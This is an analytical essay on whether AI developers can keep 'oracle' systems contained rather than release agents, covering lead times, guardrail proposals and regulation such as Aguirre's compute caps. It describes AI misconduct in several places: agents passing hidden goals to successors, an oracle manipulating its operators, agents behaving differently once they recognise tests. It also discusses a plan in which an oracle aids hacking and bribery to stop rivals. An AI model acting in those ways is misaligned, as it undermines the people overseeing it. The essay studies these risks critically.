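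It is harder to predict what developers would do with much more capable systems. They became more cautious as their models became more dangerous, from limits on a browser in 2023 to pauses and a shelved release in 2026. If this continues, a developer might keep a superintelligent system contained for years. But the value of releasing a system will probably also grow with its abilities, and most of the pauses so far lasted only weeks. A handful of decisions, nearly all from a single year, is too little evidence to tell whether caution or the incentive to release will be stronger.

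The developers also had clear warnings, because people noticed what their agents did during tests. A more capable system might give none. No company at the frontier has tried to build a highly capable oracle and keep it that way, so we cannot tell from the record whether a determined developer would succeed. LawZero's Scientist AI is the closest attempt, but it was still at an early stage in the summer of 2026.

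## Whether one safe oracle could protect against other developers' agents

Sotala's argument would be much weaker if the first developer to build an oracle could use it to protect everyone before rivals caught up. Containing that one system might then be enough, because its answers would help people deal with the rivals' systems. Proponents have suggested three ways an oracle could provide this protection.

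| Use of the oracle | What people ask it | Who has to act on the answers | Does the plan need an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a safe agent | How to build and test an agent with acceptable goals | The owners' engineers | Yes, because the agent is the product |
| Stopping rivals | Technical questions whose answers bring money, information or influence | The owners' staff, and probably governments | Not in principle, but people work slowly |
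| Guarding other agents | How likely a proposed action is to cause harm | Everyone who runs an agent | Yes, because the guardrail checks one |

### Designing a safe agent

Bengio and colleagues want researchers to use Scientist AI to build superintelligent systems more safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents. An agent that helped design its successor could try to pass on its own goals, a risk that a system without goals would not pose.

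The owners would ask the oracle for a blueprint, and also how the proposed agent would behave in situations nobody has tried and which tests would reveal a hidden goal. Engineers can check some of the answers, for example by trying to reproduce a flaw the oracle reports in a training method. But they can't easily check a prediction that the agent will still behave well once it is more capable than they are.

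The same oracle would make an unsafe agent easier to build. A short program is enough to turn the oracle into an agent, but nobody yet knows how to specify the goals a safe agent needs. If the method for building the oracle leaked, a reckless group would have much less work left to do than a careful one.

Even a finished safe agent would not protect people from unsafe ones just by existing. Other developers would have to adopt its design, and they would do so willingly only if it performed nearly as well as their own. Otherwise, the safe agent would have to stop them itself. Either way, the plan ends with a release, so containment protects people only while the owners prepare for it.

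### Six months with the only oracle

Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that a powerful tool might give its owners enough of an advantage to stop their rivals. The idea came up again in 2018, in a LessWrong discussion of Ben Pace's post *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (existential risk). Pace recommended, among other things, focusing on technical solutions rather than political or societal ones, because he thought humanity had a better record with technical problems. Sotala offered oracle AI as a counterexample.

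Another participant replied that useful research on oracles instead addressed whether a group that had the only oracle for six months could save the world rather than end it. The participant claimed that everyone who had made real progress on oracle safety, including Armstrong, wanted to gain a decisive strategic advantage quickly and use it to bring about a good future. This is one person's account of what others privately believed, and the participant admitted that it was hard to verify because nobody could have published such an aim in a serious academic journal in the 2010s.

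*An AI-in-a-box success model*, a 2022 post by someone with a background in high-frequency trading, describes how such a plan might work. People make the long-term plan, divide it into steps, and ask the oracle only technical questions whose answers they can test quickly. They also avoid irreversible actions. The oracle is "myopic", meaning it seeks only the reward for its current answer, as the low-bandwidth oracle does.

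The post illustrates this with a plan that its author calls stupid and expects others to improve:

1. The owners make $100 billion. They ask the oracle for an easily understood algorithm that predicts short-term share prices.
2. They find out who is working on general AI. Their profits could pay for an intelligence agency with ten times the budget of the US National Security Agency, and the oracle could find unknown software flaws that let the agency break into computers.
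3. They make the researchers stop. The example uses bribes, which the author admits would not work.

The owners could test the trading algorithm within a day by making 1,000 trades in 50 markets. If the trades were independent, an algorithm with no skill, which would win half its trades on average, would win at least 550 in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. The owners could test a software flaw even faster by trying it on their own computer.

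But the oracle contributes least to the third step, which is the one that would answer Sotala. The owners could use money and surveillance to identify their rivals, but that wouldn't make any of them stop. The author expects government projects to be the biggest remaining problem and hopes people can find creative ways to deal with them. The plan also involves hacking and bribery, so a government that discovered it might respond as it would to an attack.

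Although people could carry out every step without an AI agent, a trading algorithm that places its own orders is already a narrow agent, and the owners would want to automate the tedious work of monitoring thousands of researchers. With only six months, they would have a strong reason to connect the oracle directly to both systems.

The post also proposes a second kind of oracle, one that strongly prefers its human operators staying in power to another AI taking over. It would have a reason to give good strategic advice, but it might also manipulate its operators whenever it had little to lose by doing so. The author would therefore restrict it to short answers and ask a myopic oracle to criticise them. A commenter liked the idea of myopic oracles but knew of no way to verify that a system was myopic.

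### How long a lead lasts

Recent competition suggests that six months would be a long lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. A developer with a seven-week lead would have to complete the six-month plan in about a quarter of the time.

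These figures count models, however, so a company appears to lose its lead when its own newer model takes first place. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, followed by its o1 for another 98. OpenAI therefore held first place for at least 194 days, or more than six months. On Epoch's scores, its o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro later led for 161 days in 2025, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

Measuring a lead by how long a company stays in first place can overstate it. Suppose a rival matches o1-mini after four months, when o1 is already available. OpenAI is still in first place, but if o1-mini had been the oracle in the plan, its owners would have had a lead of four months, not six.

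The latest scores fit the general pattern. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, a score of 161.0. It had earlier given OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, a score of 159.4. If Fable 5 took first place on its release, GPT-5.5 Pro had led for 47 days. The margin is small compared with the uncertainty in both scores, so the two models may be equally capable.

Anyone can download and run an open model, so no single company can control access to its capabilities. From January to May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed models, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure treats an open model as having caught up if the older closed model is not significantly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the gap is six months. Owners of the only oracle would therefore have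 about four to six months to deal with a few rival companies before they also had to deal with everyone who owned enough computers.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. An American company might therefore have six months before a Chinese competitor caught up, but much less before another American company did.

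All these comparisons use released models, and developers do not always release their best ones. Suppose company A finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while company B finishes an equally good one in March and releases it in April. Judged by release dates, B appears to be a month ahead, although A finished two months earlier. If both companies waited equally long to release, the public gap would match the real one. A developer planning to use an oracle in secret would have a reason to delay release, so the public record might not show its lead at all.

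Precautions also shorten a developer's lead. Pace quotes a dialogue by Yudkowsky in which a character estimates that a secure project will take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound. Suppose the leader could build an oracle in eight months without precautions, and its nearest rival could build a comparable system in 14. With precautions, the leader would need 12 months, leaving only two to use the oracle before the rival finished. If the leader instead needed a year without precautions and the rival was still six months behind, taking precautions would mean both finished after 18 months.

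The 2022 post expresses hope that a safe oracle will be considerably easier to build than a safe agent, which would reduce this delay. An oracle that helped improve its successor could also extend the lead. Past leads are a poor guide to how much, because people still did most of the research then.

### Why others might not trust the leader

The participant who defended the six-month plan also explained why researchers rarely discuss it in public. Saying that the only good outcome involves one project gaining decisive power sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

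Outsiders would have good reasons to refuse. A group that wanted to protect the world and a group that wanted to rule it would both begin by getting rich, watching their rivals and keeping quiet, so nobody could tell them apart until it was too late to stop either. Even a group with good intentions could change its mind once it had power, or a government could seize its oracle.

An oracle's owners could earn some trust by publishing their questions and letting other people vote on them, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed. But publishing a question about how to stop a rival would warn the rival, so owners whose plan depends on surprise can't offer the best evidence of their good intentions.

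The plan might also speed up the race it is meant to end. Sotala called trying to be first "super-risky", because a developer in a race doesn't have time to make its system safe. He added that preventing such a race is a social problem. If rivals learn that the winner intends to shut them down, they have more to lose by coming second. In the race model, greater enmity leads teams to take fewer precautions.

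Defenders answer that the alternatives are worse. The participant expected the world to end if several organisations kept oracles for a significant time, so a careful developer that declined to take the lead would leave it to someone else. Another commenter in the same discussion argued similarly that voluntary compliance with bans on AI research would give the advantage to institutions that cared less about ethics. The 2022 post compares the situation to a losing game, in which the right move is whichever one still has some chance of winning.

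The answer depends on how likely developers are to reach an agreement. If they have no chance, even a dangerous plan may be the best one available. But if they have a reasonable chance, a secret attempt to gain decisive power could destroy that chance.

The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial test of whether a country with a technological lead can stop its rivals from catching up. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused, and the American government did not use its weapons to stop the Soviet programme. The four-year lead was not enough because the United States was unwilling to do what stopping the Soviet Union would have required. A superintelligent oracle might suggest better options, but its owners would still have to decide how much force to use if persuasion failed.

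### A guardrail for other developers' agents

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to check other developers' agents, which would let those developers keep their agents and wouldn't require anyone to gain power over rivals. Scientist AI would check each action before the agent carried it out, much as its guardrail checks its own answers, and block any that were too risky. The team presents this as a pragmatic measure in case society builds highly capable agents despite the danger.

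In this arrangement, Scientist AI is no longer strictly an oracle, because its answers take effect without a person's decision, though it can only block what the agent proposes. Its mistakes can still cause problems. Suppose an electricity company's agent proposes 10,000 adjustments a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to handle about 100 needless stoppages a day, and the company would be tempted to raise the limit or remove the guardrail.

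A guardrail also protects people only from the agents that have one. Suppose ten developers each release an agent with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a guardrail reduces that chance to 1%. Without any guardrails, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%. If all ten developers install them, it falls to just under 10%. If one developer refuses, it is about 18%, nearly twice as high.

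The developer that refuses to install a guardrail is also unlikely to be typical. Bengio and colleagues expect that some people may deliberately release dangerous systems because they misjudge the risk, consider the profits worth it, or want AI to replace humanity. None of these people has much reason to install a guardrail. If the one unguarded agent had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 54%, even if the other nine developers behaved carefully.

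People could protect what a reckless developer's agent might attack or need, without relying on the developer's cooperation. For instance, a company that makes DNA to order could ask an oracle whether a requested sequence would help someone build a dangerous virus. This check would work even if the agent placing the order had no guardrail, but every such company would have to use it.

Software security provides a small real example of a developer sharing its lead with defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. Partners in its Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix them before the public could use it. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. Epoch interprets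 this as a sign that AI is finding flaws on a large scale, though the count doesn't show how many computers received the fixes.

Mythos Preview searched for flaws autonomously, but an oracle that could read a program's code might report many of the same flaws, and engineers could write the repairs. A short lead is most useful for this kind of defence because software companies can send a repair to millions of computers within days. Vaccines against a new virus take months to test and manufacture, so a seven-week lead would give much less protection against an agent that could design such a virus.

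## How other developers could be made to keep their systems contained

If an oracle can't protect people from other developers' agents in time, someone has to persuade or compel those developers to contain their agents. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) separated the technical challenge of designing safe AI from the social challenge of getting developers to choose safe designs, and concentrated on the second.

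### Rules and motives

Baum divided the possible measures into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures come from outside a community of developers. They include constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, and incentives, which make designs more or less attractive. A fine for giving a model control of a bank account would be an extrinsic measure. Intrinsic measures change what developers themselves want, for example through stigma, messages from people they respect, or social norms, such as a professional norm that makes engineers ashamed to give a model that control.

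Whether extrinsic measures work also depends on how people feel about them. Most dog owners obey laws that require them to clean up after their dogs, even though the authorities rarely enforce these laws. But some people believe that a constitutional ban on flag burning would lead to more of it, because burning a flag would become a protest against the ban. Baum borrowed these examples from other fields because he found little research on how to promote beneficial AI, so they don't show whether a rule about AI would backfire.

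Intrinsic measures have a limit, because Sotala's argument holds if even one developer releases its system. A norm that persuades nine developers out of ten could still leave the tenth willing to release its system. However, some of the tenth developer's staff may share the norm. If 100 employees know about a secret release and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A law protecting people who made such reports would make the norm more effective.

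### Proposals that draw a line at autonomy

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. Co-author Yoshua Bengio later led the work on Scientist AI.

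They want a ban because they doubt that tests would reveal the danger. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Michael Cohen said that years of successful tests on weaker agents would be no evidence of how the first agent that could recognise a test would behave.

Regulators would enforce the ban mainly by controlling the resources needed to build such an agent. Cohen and colleagues also want mandatory reporting. A breach would show up as an unreported or oversized training run, before the agent had done anything. Cohen suggested exempting systems trained with too little computing power to be dangerous, and systems that only imitate people. He accepted that the ban would still cover some harmless systems.

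It is unclear which side of the line chatbots fall on. Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid", because their strength comes from imitating human text but developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen results. One of his own designs would be easier to classify, as an agent with a very short horizon. A person talks to an AI in a sealed room, and the AI's episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect its reward. Cohen conceded that this design would be inconvenient for some uses, because the AI could not interact quickly with the economy.

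Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to a narrower class of systems. They describe five levels of autonomy:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that programmers have written.
3. The model chooses which function to run and what to put into it.
4. The model decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
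5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They oppose the fifth level when the system can go beyond limits that people set in advance. Their evidence comes from product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, which they sorted by values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, but this is a reasoned assessment, and they did not measure how often agents at each level cause accidents. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

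The levels do not always match the danger. A coding agent on an isolated computer writes and runs new code but can do little damage, while an agent limited to ready-made functions is only at the fourth level, even if one of them transfers money. Mitchell and colleagues do not name an enforcer. They call for reliable ways to override agents and new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits, so regulators would not yet have a dependable way to detect a breach.

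The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives the most detailed plan in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, mainly in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would permit "tool AI", which lacks at least one of these. He uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky, to include both bidding programs that act on their own and powerful oracles.

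Aguirre would stop the most powerful systems with two caps on computation, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model and produce its output, or run a system at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The second cap is roughly what 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips can do at full speed. Developers would have to report to a regulator once they reached one-hundredth of either cap.

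National regulators would enforce these rules at first, followed by an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They would detect breaches through reports from chip owners and, later, from the chips themselves. *Compute accounting technical details* and the appendices that follow it also set requirements for systems below the caps. A general and highly intelligent oracle would need registration before training, and independent audits and an approved safety case before use. One that was also autonomous would need approval before training and a built-in shutdown switch that nobody could remove.

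Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that a model trained within a computing limit could still become a capable agent, because much of an agent's skill can come from computing it does while working, such as searching through thousands of plans. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, falls well within Aguirre's cap on training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For this model, that gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about one twenty-seventh of the cap.

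Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience showed that sequences of up to 99 actions carried very little risk, regulators could allow 100, and so on. Software can count its own actions even when nobody can observe all their effects. But a user could reset the count by clicking "continue" without reading anything, and an agent that behaved well for 999 steps might still cause harm on the next one.

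### A legal adviser that files lawsuits

Suppose a company sells a model that answers questions about housing law. A landlord with 3,000 flats connects it to a program. Every night, the program queries the model about what to do about each tenant's rent, sends the letters the model drafts, files claims through the court's website, and includes any replies in the next night's queries. The model gets a new law wrong, and the program wrongly files for eviction against 40 families.

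The landlord built the agent in the sense that it carried out the conversion, but the model's developer supplied nearly all of the agent's ability, and a contractor may have written the program. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* defines agentic systems by their ability to pursue complex goals with limited supervision, and divides responsibility among the model's developer, the business that deploys the system, and the user, so there is no need to pick one builder. Here the landlord is both deployer and user.

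The proposals would reach these parties differently:

| Proposal | The model's developer | The landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Probably not covered if the model only answers questions | Covered if the program is capable enough and plans far enough ahead, but there is no training run to detect |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered, because the program runs no new code |
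| Keep the Future Human | Covered unless the model is weak, narrow or passive | Covered as the operator if the whole system is capable, general and autonomous |
| Osogami | Not covered | Covered if the program takes more steps than the limit allows |

Aguirre's definition of "passive" matters most for oracles. A passive system must have very little ability to carry out complex tasks without people, "even under modest modification". Aguirre says he wants to permit oracles, but they might fail this test because a short program can turn a capable oracle into an agent. He gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy. Auto-GPT soon turned GPT-4 into an agent, though a poor one, and a better model in the same program could be strongly autonomous.

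A more workable rule would give each party a separate duty. Whoever connects a model's answers to real actions would have to supervise those actions, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers would have to check whether customers were making such connections without permission. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* describes a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and others to give agents identifiers before deployment. An identifier on the landlord's court filings could show that software had sent them and who was running it, but someone who wanted to hide an agent would leave the identifier off.

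### Whether existing law separates agents from advisers

The main AI laws do not base their duties on whether a system only answers questions or also acts. The EU AI Act defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy" and lists both recommendations and decisions among their outputs, so it covers oracles and agents alike. For general-purpose models, extra duties depend mainly on capability, and the Act presumes that a model has high capability if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether these duties apply.

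Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends on what people use it for. A model that helps a judge apply the law can be high-risk even if it only answers questions, while the landlord's program probably isn't. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer to making the distinction. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Advice can therefore fall under the rule even when a person formally makes the final choice.

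California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model evading control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers must therefore consider the dangers of autonomy, but the law also covers text-only models of the same size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers of the largest models.

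China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services that produce text, images and other content for the public. Further rules, in force since July 2026, cover services that imitate human interaction. These newer rules could cover a friendly chatbot but not a program that files lawsuits without conversing with anyone. None of these AI laws gives a developer separate duties just because a customer has turned its oracle into an agent.

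### Making developers pay for harm

Under ordinary fault-based liability, the 40 families would have to show that someone had been careless. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, so that victims would need to show only that the system caused the harm. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could recover the full amount from any responsible party. If the families' losses came to $2 million and the landlord had only $500,000, they could claim the rest from the developer.

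Systems that are weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe would remain under the fault-based rule, so developers would have a reason to sell an oracle rather than an agent. Suppose an agent would earn a developer $50 million a year more than an oracle but cause $80 million of harm, and victims could prove carelessness in a quarter of cases. Under the fault-based rule, the developer would pay $20 million in damages and still make $30 million more than it would by selling the oracle. Under strict liability, it would pay the full $80 million and make $30 million less.

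Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make them strictly liable, so plaintiffs would still have to prove the rest of their case.

Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. In the earlier example of a release worth $10 billion with a 1% chance of disaster, the developer would keep the system contained only if it expected to pay more than $1 trillion after a disaster. A developer worth $100 billion would therefore need at least $900 billion of insurance, with a premium that reflected the risk. By comparison, American nuclear operators together have about $16 billion of cover for an accident.

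Compulsory insurance is more promising for smaller harms. An insurer could charge the landlord less if a lawyer approved every court filing, so the landlord would have a financial reason to use human review before anything went wrong. Aguirre also wants judges to be able to halt dangerous work and executives to be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts couldn't compensate anyone after a disaster that killed everyone, and Aguirre accepts that regulation, rather than liability, will have to prevent large-scale disasters.

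### What the agreements of 2026 require

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, from the same year, does not legally bind its signatories. Public pledges are also easy to withdraw. In February of that year, Semafor reported that Anthropic was dropping an earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

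President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might discover a planned release, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop it.

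The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI, due to begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "superintelligence", or SI, for AI in general. On 11 November, the Russian state agency Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. None of this would require either country to contain a system.

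An agreement on 19 November came closer to a limit on agents. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Trump and Xi Jinping, meeting in Shenzhen, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, nobody can tell which actions are "major", or whether an officer who watches a weapon and can stop it counts as "involved".

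Further limits on AI face political resistance in the United States. VOA reported that Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Restrictions on autonomy would prevent some useful work as well as some disasters. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for rigid limits, which would also block valuable new uses. They prefer flexible duties, which they compare to a leash that gives a dog some freedom while a person holds it. This approach suits a hospital that can adjust its safeguards as it learns. It is harder to apply to a program that files hundreds of claims overnight with nobody supervising it.

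Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by delaying autonomous general AI, since specialised tools could still help scientists develop drugs and other technologies. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer, and he considers this a real loss. He argues that people can build autonomous general AI later, once they know how to make it safe, but can't undo a catastrophe. That is a good argument for waiting when the risk is extinction, although someone who is already ill may not live to benefit. It is a weaker argument for delaying agents that could do only limited and reversible damage.

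Limits could also concentrate power. A licensing system expensive enough to exclude reckless start-ups would exclude many careful ones too. A government could exempt its own military, and whoever controlled the permissions built into chips could switch off other people's systems. Aguirre acknowledges the concern about concentrated power in a later chapter of Keep the Future Human.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, tries to address this problem in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI research so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Developers would publish what happens in their most advanced training centres, and companies in several countries could build similarly capable systems. This would spread power more widely but also increase the number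 of developers that might release one. The plan therefore depends heavily on the agreement holding.

### Evasion and what verification would have to show

A ban in one country may move the work to another. Aguirre therefore wants limits on the most dangerous systems to be international, and Cohen suggests treaties or restrictions on other countries' access to the necessary resources. Such measures are more practical than they would be for ordinary software because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Rediff reported that the United States would restrict sales of these chips to China, but export controls slow a rival and don't reveal how it uses the chips it has.

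Hardware limits also weaken with time. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in four years, close to the level at which Aguirre would only require a report. Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps, which would affect more ordinary users as chips got faster.

To confirm that developers were keeping their systems contained, inspectors would need evidence that:

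- nobody was training a dangerous system in secret;
- copies of the declared systems ran only on known computers;
- people, rather than programs, decided whether to act on the answers;
- those people had enough time and knowledge to reject an answer.

Chips could supply some of this evidence. Aguirre describes chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a regulator renews their permission. They could also produce cryptographic proof of how much computing went into a model. These features would help inspectors find secret training and unauthorised copies. They would not show whether a lawyer reads a model's answer or a program files it in court, because the chip performs the same calculation in both cases.

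Aguirre tries to reassure companies that inspectors would need only usage data from the hardware and would not see the models or their users' data. This would protect privacy, but it would also keep inspectors from seeing most of what distinguishes an oracle from an agent. Kokotajlo's plan has a similar gap, because data centres that serve customers would stay private, and most conversions of oracles into agents would happen there.

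Usage data could still reveal some of them. At two minutes per answer, one person would need 100 hours to read the answers to the landlord's 3,000 questions, so an account that sent that many questions in one night would clearly be acting without proper review. A loop that made one important decision a day would look like a careful reader. To catch it, an inspector would have to visit the customer, see what happens to the answers, and check whether anyone there has ever refused to follow one.
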